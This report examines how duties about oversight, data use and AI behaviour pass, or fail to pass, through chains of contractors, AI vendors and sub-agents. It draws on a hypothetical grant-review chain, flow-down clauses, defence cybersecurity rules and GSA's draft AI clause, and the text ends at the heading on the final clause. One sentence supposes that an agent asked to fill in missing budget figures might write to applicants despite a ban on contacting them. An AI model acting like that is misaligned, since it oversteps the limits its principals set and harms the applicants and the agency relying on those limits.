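# Accountability through nested chains of AI delegation in contracted work

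## What a chain of AI delegation is and what must survive each link

A chain of AI delegation forms when an organisation hires a firm, the firm does part of the work with an AI product, and that product relies on models or AI agents (software that plans and acts towards a goal) run by other companies. Long supply chains are not new, but software can now add links by itself while the work is going on. Many of the companies in the chain have never heard of the organisation that ordered the work. That organisation usually has rules about how the work may be done, but it can write them only into its contract with the firm it hired.

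In a hypothetical case, a government agency (the customer) hires a consultancy (the prime contractor) to assess 10,000 grant files. The consultancy buys a document-analysis agent from a software vendor. To read a file, the agent sends the text to a general-purpose model, which the vendor accesses through a cloud platform. The agent sends foreign-language pages to another firm's translation agent. The translation firm runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own servers.

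The agency's contract with the consultancy sets three requirements: a person must review every refusal (oversight), nobody may keep the files or train a model on them (data use), and no system may contact the applicants (behaviour). The consultancy can promise all this in good faith, but most of the work these promises cover happens on other companies' machines.

### Which steps create a contract

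The consultancy could have subcontracted the foreign files to a translation bureau. The two firms would then have negotiated a contract for that job, which could have included the agency's requirements. Buying a service also creates a contract, but the seller has usually written it beforehand for all its buyers. The consultancy gets the vendor's agent on standard terms that contain nothing about grant files.

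When a program calls a tool, such as a currency converter, it sends an input and gets an output back. The call creates no contract, though if another company runs the tool there is probably one already, because somebody had to open an account. Delegating to a sub-agent also consists of messages between computers, but the receiving agent has some freedom in how it does the task. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, documentation for a protocol through which agents work together, describes tools as generally predictable, with structured inputs and outputs, and agents as systems that plan, keep track of a task over time and can behave less predictably. Jones and Blount (2026) write in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* that the remote agent "owns its execution" and that the client needs no access to its internal workings.

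Jones and Blount also call an agent's published description of itself "a contract for starting an interaction". Engineers use "contract" to mean an agreed format. The description covers skills, interfaces and security requirements, but it does not commit the firm behind the agent to actions such as deleting files.

| Step in the example | Kind of step | Contract behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency to consultancy | Hiring a prime contractor | Negotiated, with the three requirements |
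| Consultancy to agent vendor | Buying a service | The vendor's standard terms |
| Document-analysis agent to general model | Calling a model | None for each call; the cloud platform's standard terms with the vendor |
| Document-analysis agent to translation agent | Delegating to a sub-agent | None for each task; the translation firm's standard terms with the vendor |
| Translation agent to open-weight model | Running a downloaded copy | A licence from a developer who takes no part in the work |

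Software can make real contracts too. The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL), covers systems that form contracts as well as systems that perform them. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Still, if the document-analysis agent chose a translation firm by itself and accepted its terms, the vendor could have a contract that none of its staff had read.

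*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from merely splitting up a task because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility. It normally excludes work simple enough for a subroutine. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a scheme for controlling what agents may access, takes the word from contract law, where it means the transfer of contractual duties from one party to another. It notes that chains of agents, unlike legal contracts, are "runtime artifacts", which software keeps checking as it runs to see whether an agent may act.

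For contracted work, delegation can be defined more simply as handing over a task together with some choice about how to do it. Agents can pass authority to each other, such as access to files or permission to spend money, but a legal duty cannot pass between them because a program cannot owe anything. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and technology, took this as its starting point in its legal statement of 7 July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. So a duty passes only between the people or firms behind the agents, and something other than the agents' messages usually has to connect those people or firms.

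### Accountability, cause and liability

Much of the writing on accountability for algorithms relies on a definition from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only volunteering information. For the same reason, Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, since a company can publish many documents without having to answer to anyone in particular.

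Bovens observes that political accountability runs in the opposite direction to delegation. Voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Civil servants then answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters. Everyone in the middle is both actor and forum. If the grant chain worked, the translation firm would likewise answer to the vendor, the vendor to the consultancy, and the consultancy to the agency, but a vendor that never asks the translation firm anything has nothing to tell the consultancy.

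Accountability differs from having caused the harm and from being liable for it. Suppose an applicant's letter states that a partner's funding is "still to be confirmed", and the translation agent translates this as "refused". The document-analysis agent then scores the application as ineligible, and a hurried consultant approves the refusal. The two agents and the consultant all helped cause the refusal, but the consultancy is accountable to the agency for it, whichever error mattered most. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, note that accountable actors may include people who did not directly cause the harm but must answer for it because of their position, their ability to explain it or their ability to pay.

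Whether anyone is liable, meaning that a court would make them pay, depends on further facts. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports two sources of liability in the Taskforce's statement: responsibilities that a party takes on voluntarily, as in a contract, and liability that the law imposes whether or not the party agreed. A firm is not automatically liable for whatever its machines or human agents do. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that its liability depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions it took. So unless a contract promised a correct result, the mistranslation could have three causes and one firm that must explain it, but nobody who must pay for it.

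### Many hands and the accountability horizon

The problem of many hands is that the more parties contribute to an outcome, the harder it is to say who should answer for it. Bovens describes it in government, where an organisation's conduct often results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, and Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since updated the argument. No single person makes all the decisions in a software company. Separate teams write separate modules and build in code from elsewhere, the finished system depends on other systems, and the hardware adds its own faults. Machine learning makes the problem recursive, because a pre-trained model that a developer builds into a product is itself the work of many contributors.

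Agents add another layer. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrator, an agent that assigns sub-tasks, as having nominal authority but little visibility into how a sub-agent reasons, while the sub-agent controls the operation but lacks the wider context. The mistranslation fits this description well. The document-analysis agent had the whole file but could not check the translation, while the translation agent had one page and no indication that a grant depended on it. Regulation may not cover everyone involved. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act has no category for the third-party firms that make many of the tools agents use, since they provide neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system.

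Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, named this visibility problem the accountability horizon, the point in a chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may know nothing about firms further along the chain. For the agency, the consultancy is one step away, the vendor two, the translation firm and the cloud platform three, and the developer of the general model four. The developer's view is just as limited. It knows how it trained and tested the model but not that the text comes from grant applications, so neither it nor the agency can properly assess the risk.

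The figure of one or two steps is a judgement about how such services work, not a measurement. Some evidence on what outsiders can learn comes from the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, which describes a survey of 30 agent products as of the end of 2025. Most of them depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The researchers found no published internal safety results for 25 of the products and no information about third-party testing for 23. They used only public information, so a large customer that asked directly might learn more, but one that relies on published documents will learn little.

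Long before AI services, software had many contributors and came with licences that disclaimed responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues argue that services differ from earlier software in several ways. The provider has more control, because a service runs on its machines and it can alter the service at any time, whereas a program on a disk stayed the same until the buyer installed a new version. The chain's membership is also less stable. Developers who build in a software library know at that point what they have included, but a chain of services "may differ each time it is instantiated", and its full structure may become apparent only once there is an output. In the grant example, the translation firm receives a file that includes a letter in Polish but not one that is entirely in English.

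A provider with very many customers also has bargaining power because it depends little on any one of them. It can impose standard terms, disclaim responsibility for what happens through the service, and reserve the right to change or withdraw it. A few very large cloud companies appear at several points in the same chain. For example, the platform that hosts the general model may also store the vendor's copies of the files.

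The open-weight model in the example is a partial return to the older pattern. The translation firm holds a fixed copy that no outside company can change, and the pages need not leave its servers. But there may be no provider to ask when the model goes wrong.

Reed and colleagues note that the user of an agent sets the goal while the agent chooses the means, which can include recruiting other AIs. They give three reasons why a firm at the end of a chain may not know the risks it has taken on. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' components interact and appear only in use. A duty to disclose would help when suppliers withhold information, but much less when no supplier has noticed the risk.

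Scholars disagree about how far a failure can be traced. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, concludes that it may be impossible to identify which entity, or even which combination of entities, caused a given output. Cooper and colleagues, writing about pre-trained components, call tracing harms "an addressable technical challenge". The mistranslation suggests that both can be right. If every party kept its inputs and outputs, an investigator could find the wrong sentence in an afternoon. If the refusal had instead come from a slight bias in the general model combined with slightly awkward translations, the investigator might not be able to identify the cause even with complete logs. The agency can demand an explanation from the consultancy in either case.

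Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, use the same phrase differently, to mean a level of machine autonomy. They prove in a formal model that no scheme for assigning responsibility to individual parties can meet four conditions at once when autonomy is above this level and humans and AI agents influence each other in a loop. Two of the conditions are that nobody bears more responsibility than they could foresee and that the scheme allocates all the responsibility. A contract can drop the foresight condition by making a firm responsible for things it could not have predicted, so the theorem is less of an obstacle for a customer than the paper's title suggests.

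### Four tests for a link

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, are hopeful about chains. They consider accountability "composable": each layer answers for its own contribution, and documents, certificates and contracts carry assurance through the system. Whether they do depends on what happens at each link. Four tests help to find out: whether a duty binds the next party, whether that party can perform it, whether the party leaves evidence that reaches the customer, and whether the party faces a consequence for breach.

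Duty, evidence and consequence come from Bovens's definition of accountability, applied here to a chain. This report adds ability. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that some companies selling directly to customers will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. A customer may still want such a company to pay for what it cannot prevent, and contracts sometimes arrange this, but payment does not replace meeting the requirement itself. For example, paying damages does not retrieve an applicant's file once it has gone into a training set.

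The requirement that nobody keep the files or train on them can be lost between the vendor's document-analysis agent and the translation agent. If the translation firm's standard terms allow it to store customers' text for thirty days to improve its service, it has no contractual duty to delete the text, and the terms permit roughly what the agency forbade. The document-analysis agent could add an instruction to each task not to retain the page, but that is a message to software, and it binds the firm only if the firm has agreed to honour such messages. Data protection law may impose separate duties where the pages contain personal data.

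The translation firm has the ability to comply because it runs the model itself and can switch off storage. Compliance is harder to prove, since deletion leaves little evidence. The firm would have to produce a deletion log or a signed statement, and the vendor and then the consultancy would have to pass it on to an agency that may not know the translation firm exists. The agency can generally impose consequences only indirectly, because it has no contract with the translation firm and, under the rule of privity, generally cannot enforce the vendor's contract with that firm. It can claim against the consultancy, which can claim against the vendor, which can claim against the translation firm, but a broad disclaimer in any of those contracts is enough to stop the claim.

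The ban on contacting applicants holds up better at this link, because a translation agent without access to email cannot write to anyone, whatever its terms allow. It is less secure elsewhere in the chain, where an agent asked to fill in missing budget figures might well write to the applicant for them. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent in a long chain becomes "an unthinking router" for requests that look harmless. They want stricter "liability firebreaks", points at which responsibility stops passing down the chain, for irreversible acts such as sending an external email.

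Human review of refusals is the one requirement the translation firm cannot meet at all, because its agent gets loose pages and cannot know which will lead to a refusal. The consultancy is responsible for the review but depends on the translation firm to make it useful, since a consultant who sees only fluent English has no reason to doubt the word "refused". For the review to be worth anything, the original page must come back up the chain with the translation, and the translation must be labeled as machine-made.

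## Flow-down clauses: how a duty passes from contract to contract

Under the rule of privity, a contract generally binds only the parties to it, and only they can enforce it. In the grant example, the agency can hold the consultancy to the ban on keeping files, but not the agent vendor, which never promised the agency anything.

English and American law have relaxed half of this rule. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term that the parties wrote for its benefit, and American courts do much the same for intended beneficiaries. The consultancy and the vendor could therefore agree that the agency may enforce the vendor's promise to delete files. But two parties still cannot impose a duty on a third that has not agreed to it, so the vendor must make the promise itself. The agency needs its ban repeated in the consultancy's contract with the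 vendor, the vendor's contract with the translation firm, and any contract below that, and a flow-down clause obliges each firm to repeat it.

### The parts of a mandatory flow-down

The clause needs a trigger, a fact about a subcontract that makes it compulsory to copy the clause into it. The main American defence cybersecurity clause is DFARS 252.204-7012 (DFARS is the Pentagon's supplement to the federal buying rules). According to *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a summary by ND-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for the defence industry, a contractor must include the clause in subcontracts that will involve covered defence information or "operationally critical support". The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* notices (2013) include another clause with a much wider trigger, which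 covers every subcontract for developing or delivering information technology, "whether acquired as a service or as a supply". For the grant agency, a trigger of "any subcontract for assessing grants" might miss the translation firm, which doesn't assess grants, but "any subcontract under which a firm receives text from a grant file" would include it.

A flow-down clause also specifies the wording to copy. A clause on international nuclear inspections, printed next to the cybersecurity clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), uses the typical wording. It requires the contractor to put "the substance of this clause, including this paragraph (h)" into the relevant subcontracts. Paragraph (h) is the copying instruction itself. If the subcontract omitted that paragraph, the subcontractor would have the duty but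 no obligation to pass it on. The word "substance" lets the parties adapt the text, while the stricter cybersecurity clause allows no alteration except to identify the parties.

A self-copying clause covers every tier where its trigger is met. Other federal clauses, such as the one on reporting executive pay and first-tier subcontract awards, are written to exclude lower tiers.

Exemptions mostly protect commercial sellers, who might otherwise refuse government work or charge more for it. The defence clause covers commercial suppliers, but ND-ISAC notes that contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items are exempt. The general federal clause, FAR 52.244-6, has long been more generous. A contractor buying commercial products or services has to pass on only a listed set of clauses, though it may add a few more if it needs them to meet its own obligations. Almost every AI service is commercial,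 so whether a requirement outside the list is passed on depends on what the contractor can negotiate.

A copied clause may also conflict with the supplier's standard terms, so the contract needs an order of precedence. The federal government's usual terms for commercial purchases have ranked the seller's software licence below the core paragraphs on matters such as disputes and payment. That ranking helps the agency only in its own contract. The consultancy must obtain the same ranking from the vendor, and the vendor from a cloud platform whose online terms may well state that they override everything else. If the standard terms take precedence, the supplier can ignore the copied clause even though it is in the contract.

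Many flow-downs also require an attestation, a signed statement that the firm complies. Attestations are evidence that takes little effort to produce, and in the United States they change who can sue. Under ordinary contract law, a party can sue only the party it contracted with, but the False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its loss from anyone who knowingly causes a false claim for payment, even if the two have no contract.

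| Claimant | Defendant | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Consultancy | Breach of their contract |
| Consultancy | Agent vendor | Breach of the copied clause, if the vendor accepted it |
| Agent vendor | Translation firm | Breach of the copied clause, if the translation firm accepted it |
| Agency | Agent vendor or translation firm | No contract claim, unless a subcontract gives the agency a right to enforce it |
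| United States government | A firm at any tier | False Claims Act, if the firm knowingly caused a false claim |

The agency can also withhold payment from the consultancy or end the contract. If the vendor's terms cap its liability, the consultancy may then bear most of the loss.

### Defence cybersecurity as a test

The Pentagon has used flow-down for cybersecurity since 2013, on a far larger scale than any AI clause. PreVeil's *What is DFARS 7012*, a guide from a security vendor, lists the three main duties in the current version of DFARS 252.204-7012 as protecting the data, responding to incidents and flowing the requirements down. Protection means meeting the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret. Contractors have 72 hours to report a cyber incident. The policy behind the clause,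 in *Subpart 204.73* of the DFARS, requires contractors and subcontractors to provide "adequate security".

Before a prime contractor sends a drawing to a machine shop, it must decide whether the drawing is still covered information. If it is, the prime puts the clause in the subcontract. According to a 2018 Pentagon presentation quoted by Exostar, a supplier-management software company, the prime may not share the information with a shop that refuses the clause, or allow it on that shop's systems. This is a sensible fallback because a supplier without the duty never gets the data. If the shop accepts and later suffers a breach, it reports directly to the Pentagon and gives the report number to the firm above it, so the report reaches the customer even if the firms in between are careless.

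Outside cloud providers come under a separate rule. The contractor must ensure that any provider handling covered information meets the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, or an equivalent, and that it cooperates after an incident. The provider therefore does not have to accept the whole clause, and the contractor is accountable for choosing it. This is probably the better precedent for AI, because a hosted AI model resembles a cloud service much more than a machine shop. But FedRAMP is a security baseline, so a provider could meet it and still use a model that contacts applicants.

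For years the government mostly took contractors' word that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme was meant to check their compliance. The *About CMMC* page of the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense) explains that contractors and subcontractors that receive protected information must reach a set level before they can win a contract. Level 1 covers basic contract information and has 15 requirements. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI) and has 110 requirements. Level 3 adds further controls for the most sensitive programmes. A subcontractor's level depends on the information it will receive, so one that receives no CUI can stay at Level 1 even if the prime contractor is at Level 2.

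*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the four planned phases. Self-assessment began on 10 November 2025. Many contractors with CUI were to need an outside assessor from November 2026, Level 3 reviews were to follow in November 2027, and the programme was to cover all relevant contracts from November 2028. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase and put the later ones on hold. The clause and the self-assessments did not change.

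The department then asked industry for comments. Internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry, according to *CMMC Pause*, in which the security firm Hive Systems recounts reporting from Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) and an earlier article. A task force outlined options that included clearer marking of CUI, credit for work under other security frameworks and a narrower restart of the second phase. At the end of October 2026 the department had approved none of them. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told an audience in September that more than half of respondents favoured the pause, DefenseScoop reported. She said that how to prove contractors follow the rules "is still something that we need to resolve for."

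### What audits have found

In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General audited ten contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. The ten were not a statistical sample. The office first chose 26 contractors, then dropped 17 because their contracts had expired, they had no contracts involving CUI, or they kept the information on government systems. It added one firm from an earlier audit. A second audit, in 2022, looked at ten research contractors, and CSIS reports that all ten violated the standard. The recommendations that followed included basics such as multifactor authentication. As of December 2023, 24 of the inspector general's recommendations on contractors' cybersecurity were still open, according to the office's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023).

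Ten firms out of many thousands are too few to estimate a failure rate. These firms also had their own Pentagon contracts, so the audits provide little direct evidence about the third or fourth tier. Small suppliers further down are unlikely to do better, because they have less money for security and less contact with the customer. There does not seem to be a comparable public audit of these suppliers, even though flow-down clauses are meant to reach them.

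Two industry surveys also found a gap between contractors' confidence in their compliance and their ability to prove it. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on both surveys, which came from Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell compliance products, so they have an interest in finding a problem, but the same gap appears in a case that did not originate with vendors. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, paid $507,144 in June 2026 to settle allegations that it had failed to apply required controls for almost four years. Government assessors had scored it at minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by the compliance-software company Secureframe.

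Outside certification would produce better evidence, but there was never enough of it. ExecutiveGov puts the number of contractors that need Level 2 certification at about 80,000. By March 2026, 1,074 certifications existed, about 1.3% of that number. Certification was not yet compulsory, so this figure measures the system's progress, not how many firms were secure. CSIS counts 633 certified assessors in late 2025. If each certificate lasts three years, 80,000 firms need about 27,000 assessments a year, or 42 per assessor even if each worked alone. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon had no plan for a shortage. A note from the law firm Wiley, *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*, describes assessment organisations that were authorised without formal assurance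 that their teams had the required people.

Cost was the main official reason for the pause. Secureframe cites government estimates that put a small business's costs at about $593,800 with outside certification and $388,600 with self-assessment. On these figures, removing the outside assessor would still leave about two-thirds of the cost. A flow-down clause can require a twelve-person machine shop to run a secure network without providing the money for it.

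The duty also spreads to firms that do not need it. CSIS describes primes that impose Level 2 on small subcontractors with no current access to CUI, in case they receive some later. This takes little money from the prime, since the subcontractor bears the cost. Several industry groups told the task force that primes do this because CUI is not clearly marked. Big primes also set their own rules. L3Harris Missile Solutions asked suppliers at any tier that receive CUI to prove certification by 30 July 2026 where the prime contract required it. Secureframe notes that the Pentagon's memo of 13 July does not make primes drop requirements they have set for their own reasons.

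With the assessors on hold, enforcement relies more on the False Claims Act. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, argue that the pause may increase contractors' exposure under the Act. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation as evidence that a false certification is enough for liability, even without a breach. The MORSE case resembles that of a firm buying an AI service, because the government alleged, among other things, that MORSE had let an outside company host its email without ensuring that the host met the cloud baseline.

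### The overhaul of the federal buying rules

The government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for almost all federal purchases. Under the executive order behind the rewrite, the FAR should keep only what a statute requires or what is otherwise essential. Agencies adopt the new text through "class deviations", which take effect before the formal rules are finished. *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (Bradley) made most of the new parts effective at the Commerce Department on 15 January 2026.

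The rewrite aims to reduce the number of clauses, which should leave less for a prime to pass down to commercial suppliers. That makes it harder for an agency to add a new AI requirement to the compulsory list, and more likely that the requirement will sit in an agency's own clause, such as the one from the General Services Administration. But the rewrite also includes a proposed rule on CUI, which Secureframe describes as extending security and incident-reporting duties to nearly every federal contractor and subcontractor, including civilian ones. Firms would attest to their own compliance, with no outside assessor, and cloud services would need to meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline but not hold a full authorisation. The officials in charge intended to finish the rule before the end of 2026. A commercial AI vendor might therefore face fewer clauses overall, but much heavier duties under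 one of them.

The renumbering causes a smaller problem for clauses that are copied from one contract to another. Bradley's memorandum removes twenty provisions and clauses from Part 4 of the FAR, including the one on basic safeguarding. The 15 requirements in that clause survive unchanged under a new number in Part 40. Older contracts still cite the old number, so a prime and its subcontractor can owe the same duty under different clause numbers. The rewrite also leaves open who has to identify protected information, which matters because a trigger based on the type of information does not work if nobody labels the information. Kyzer (2026), in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, says contractors are still struggling with how protected information gets identified.

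### How often a clause survives five links

Suppose that each contract in a chain contains the clause intact nine times in ten, and that the links are independent. The chance that all five contracts in a five-link chain contain it is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59,

or about 59%. To reach 95% over five links, each link would have to succeed about 99% of the time. And a firm can accept a clause and then break it. If each of the five firms that receive the clause also obeys it nine times in ten, the chance that all five both have the duty and perform it falls to about 35%.

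The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and real links are not independent. With five links that each succeed 90% of the time, the share of chains that survive can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 50% if failures never coincide, because each link then breaks a different tenth of the chains, and 90% if they always coincide, because the same tenth fails at every link.

Real chains are probably closer to the second case. A prime contractor that checks its suppliers' suppliers improves several links together, and if one firm garbles a clause, every tier below receives the garbled version. This makes the average chain more likely to be sound, but it also makes failures cluster. Many chains also depend on the same few cloud and model companies. An agency with 100 independent contracts could expect about 59 to be sound, but if all 100 depend on one model provider that refuses the clause, none will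 be.

### Does flow-down suit AI chains?

The case for using flow-down clauses in AI chains assumes four things. First, every link is a contract, so there is always somewhere to put the clause. Second, suppliers accept the terms because they want the work. Third, each firm knows its suppliers in advance and can sign them up before the work starts. Fourth, the duty means the same thing at each tier, so copying the clause preserves the duty. If all four are true, everyone who handles a grant file has a contractual duty to somebody to meet the agency's requirements.

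Most links in an AI chain have a contract, but the flow-down clause may not cover it. The vendor probably opened its cloud account long before the consultancy won the grant work, and it uses the account for all its customers, so it is debatable whether the account is a "subcontract" for that work. The defence clause avoids this question for cloud services by making the contractor responsible for whichever provider it uses. The open-weight model has a licence but no supplier doing any work, so a flow-down clause has to bind the translation firm that runs the copy.

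The second premise, that the provider will accept the clause, is weaker. Defence suppliers accept it because the Pentagon is their main or only customer, and because they can't get the data they need for the work if they refuse. A model provider with millions of customers would hardly notice losing the grant contract. Under FedRAMP, a cloud company that meets one shared baseline can sell to many agencies, and model providers might accept a common standard for the same reason. Data protection law can also compel acceptance by requiring certain terms in sub-processor contracts. A clause drafted by one grant agency doesn't open up sales to other agencies, and no law requires providers to accept it.

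Defence primes choose suppliers over weeks or months and can check their status before signing. An agent that selects a translation service at runtime may take less than a second, which leaves no time to negotiate. The vendor could limit the agent to firms that have already signed the clause. The Pentagon's 2018 fallback would then become a software check that stops the agent from sending a page to any firm that hasn't signed. This would make the third premise hold again but leave the agent less flexible, for instance when no approved firm can read Georgian. Every firm further down the chain whose agents choose their own suppliers would need such a list too, or the same problem would recur at the next link.

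Even in defence, the same clause can impose different duties. The cybersecurity clause originally required whichever version of the NIST standard was in force when the government invited bids, so contracts of different dates could have required different versions. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* explains that the Pentagon fixed the version at Revision 2. The proposed civilian rule uses Revision 3, so a supplier to both defence and civilian agencies may have to meet both revisions.

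Any firm with a network can generally apply security controls, but the agency's three requirements do not all transfer so easily. The ban on contacting applicants works well when copied, because it means the same for a translation firm as for a consultancy. The ban on keeping files works fairly well, once the parties agree on whether a temporary backup counts. The requirement that a person review every refusal does not work at all, since the translation firm never sees a refusal. Its contract needs a different duty, such as returning the original page with each translation. A clause that allows no alteration rules out this substitution. A clause that passes on only the "substance" of a requirement permits it, but leaves the drafting to the vendor, which may know very little about how the agency decides on grants.

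## Government clauses written for AI: the United States and Australia

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the contracts through which much of the US government buys commercial goods and services. In 2026 it drafted a clause for AI, GSAR 552.239-7001 (the GSAR is GSA's supplement to the FAR), and rewrote it twice in under seven months. Much of the argument between versions was about which firms below the prime contractor should have obligations to the government. The March draft covered every firm that helped supply the AI. The June draft sorted the firms by role. The final text, in force since 19 October 2026, bases the obligations on who handles the government's data.

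### The March draft

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was meant for any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, a law firm's comparison of the two drafts, the March draft counted as a "Service Provider" every firm that supplied, ran or licensed an AI system, even indirectly and even without being a subcontractor. The prime contractor was responsible for each such firm's compliance with the whole clause. In the grant example, the consultancy would have been responsible for compliance by the agent vendor, the cloud platform, the translation firm and the developer of the general model. Arguably this would have included the developer of the open-weight model, since publishing a model under a licence is a way of licensing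 it.

This approach has an advantage over ordinary flow-down, because the agency's claim against the consultancy doesn't depend on anyone copying a clause correctly at the fourth link. But it gives the duty to a firm that may be unable to perform it. Prime contractors typically cannot see or control the training data, model architecture or development processes of AI providers further up, according to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, that company would have certified that its model provider complied with every provision of the clause, even though its only agreement with the provider was a set of click-through terms it could not negotiate. If the provider changed its practices, the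 certification would immediately become false, and the company might not find out for months.

Law firms that advise contractors have an interest in lighter duties, but their complaint about visibility is hard to dismiss because it describes the accountability horizon. GSA could have replied that a prime contractor can refuse a supplier that will not answer questions. That argument is stronger for a machine shop than for a leading language model, which has few substitutes, and the other providers may offer much the same terms.

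The draft also gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". This wording is close to the demand behind the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes that dispute as the background to the clause.

### The June draft and the objections to it

On 17 June GSA published a revised clause whose narrower title referred to safeguarding data within large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots and most AI agents). Jenner & Block explain that it replaced the single category of "Service Provider" with four roles: LLM Developer, LLM System Operator, LLM System Integrator and LLM Service Provider. Each role had its own supplementary clause for the prime contractor to pass down, with duties suited to that role.

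That was a sensible way to avoid copying one duty word for word to firms that do different things. A developer can document how it trained a model, but it cannot delete a grant file it never received. In practice, though, the roles can overlap. The agent vendor in the grant example combines other companies' models into a product, runs the product and sells access to it, so it might have been an integrator, an operator and a service provider at once.

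The prime contractor's burden became lighter in other ways. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a trade-secrets exception to the documentation duties and a cap on the contractor's liability for decommissioning a system. The government would also have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. But the flow-down still had to reach the whole LLM supply chain, including firms that "may not be party to the prime contract" (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). Even a clause written for the developer's role has to be part of a contract, and the developer may not have one with the prime contractor.

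GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, argued that most contractors do not run the model and can answer only for what they control. It also found the phrase "processed by", on which the clause's scope depended, ambiguous. This complaint is fair. If an agent searches a folder of 10,000 files and sends 300 of them to a model, the clause's scope depends on whether the model has "processed" the whole folder or only the 300.

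Commenters disagreed about where the duties should go instead. BSA, the enterprise software trade association, wanted to limit the clause to LLM developers and to service providers that design, build, deploy and operate custom systems for the government. It said other service providers "will unlikely be able to comply". But the Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, told GSA that the flow-down was unworkable for developers that release open-weight models.

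The developer of an open-weight model does not sell it or negotiate terms with its users, and may never learn that the translation firm exists. Nobody in the grant chain has a purchase contract with the developer that could include a clause, and they have little to offer the developer for agreeing to one later.

Nvidia's proposal would avoid this problem. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia would benefit from this rule because it publishes open-weight models, but the rule makes good sense for duties about data. The translation firm receives the applicants' letters and can switch off storage on its own servers, while the model's developer can do neither.

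The rule is less convincing for duties about behaviour. Whether an agent obeys an instruction never to contact applicants depends partly on how a developer trained the underlying model, and that developer may never have handled a grant file. If obligations apply only to firms that handle the data, the developer may have none, even though it has the most influence over the model's general behaviour.

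Other companies objected more broadly. Will (2026) reported in the FedScoop article *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major issues with the June draft, including that it might exclude open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

### The final clause

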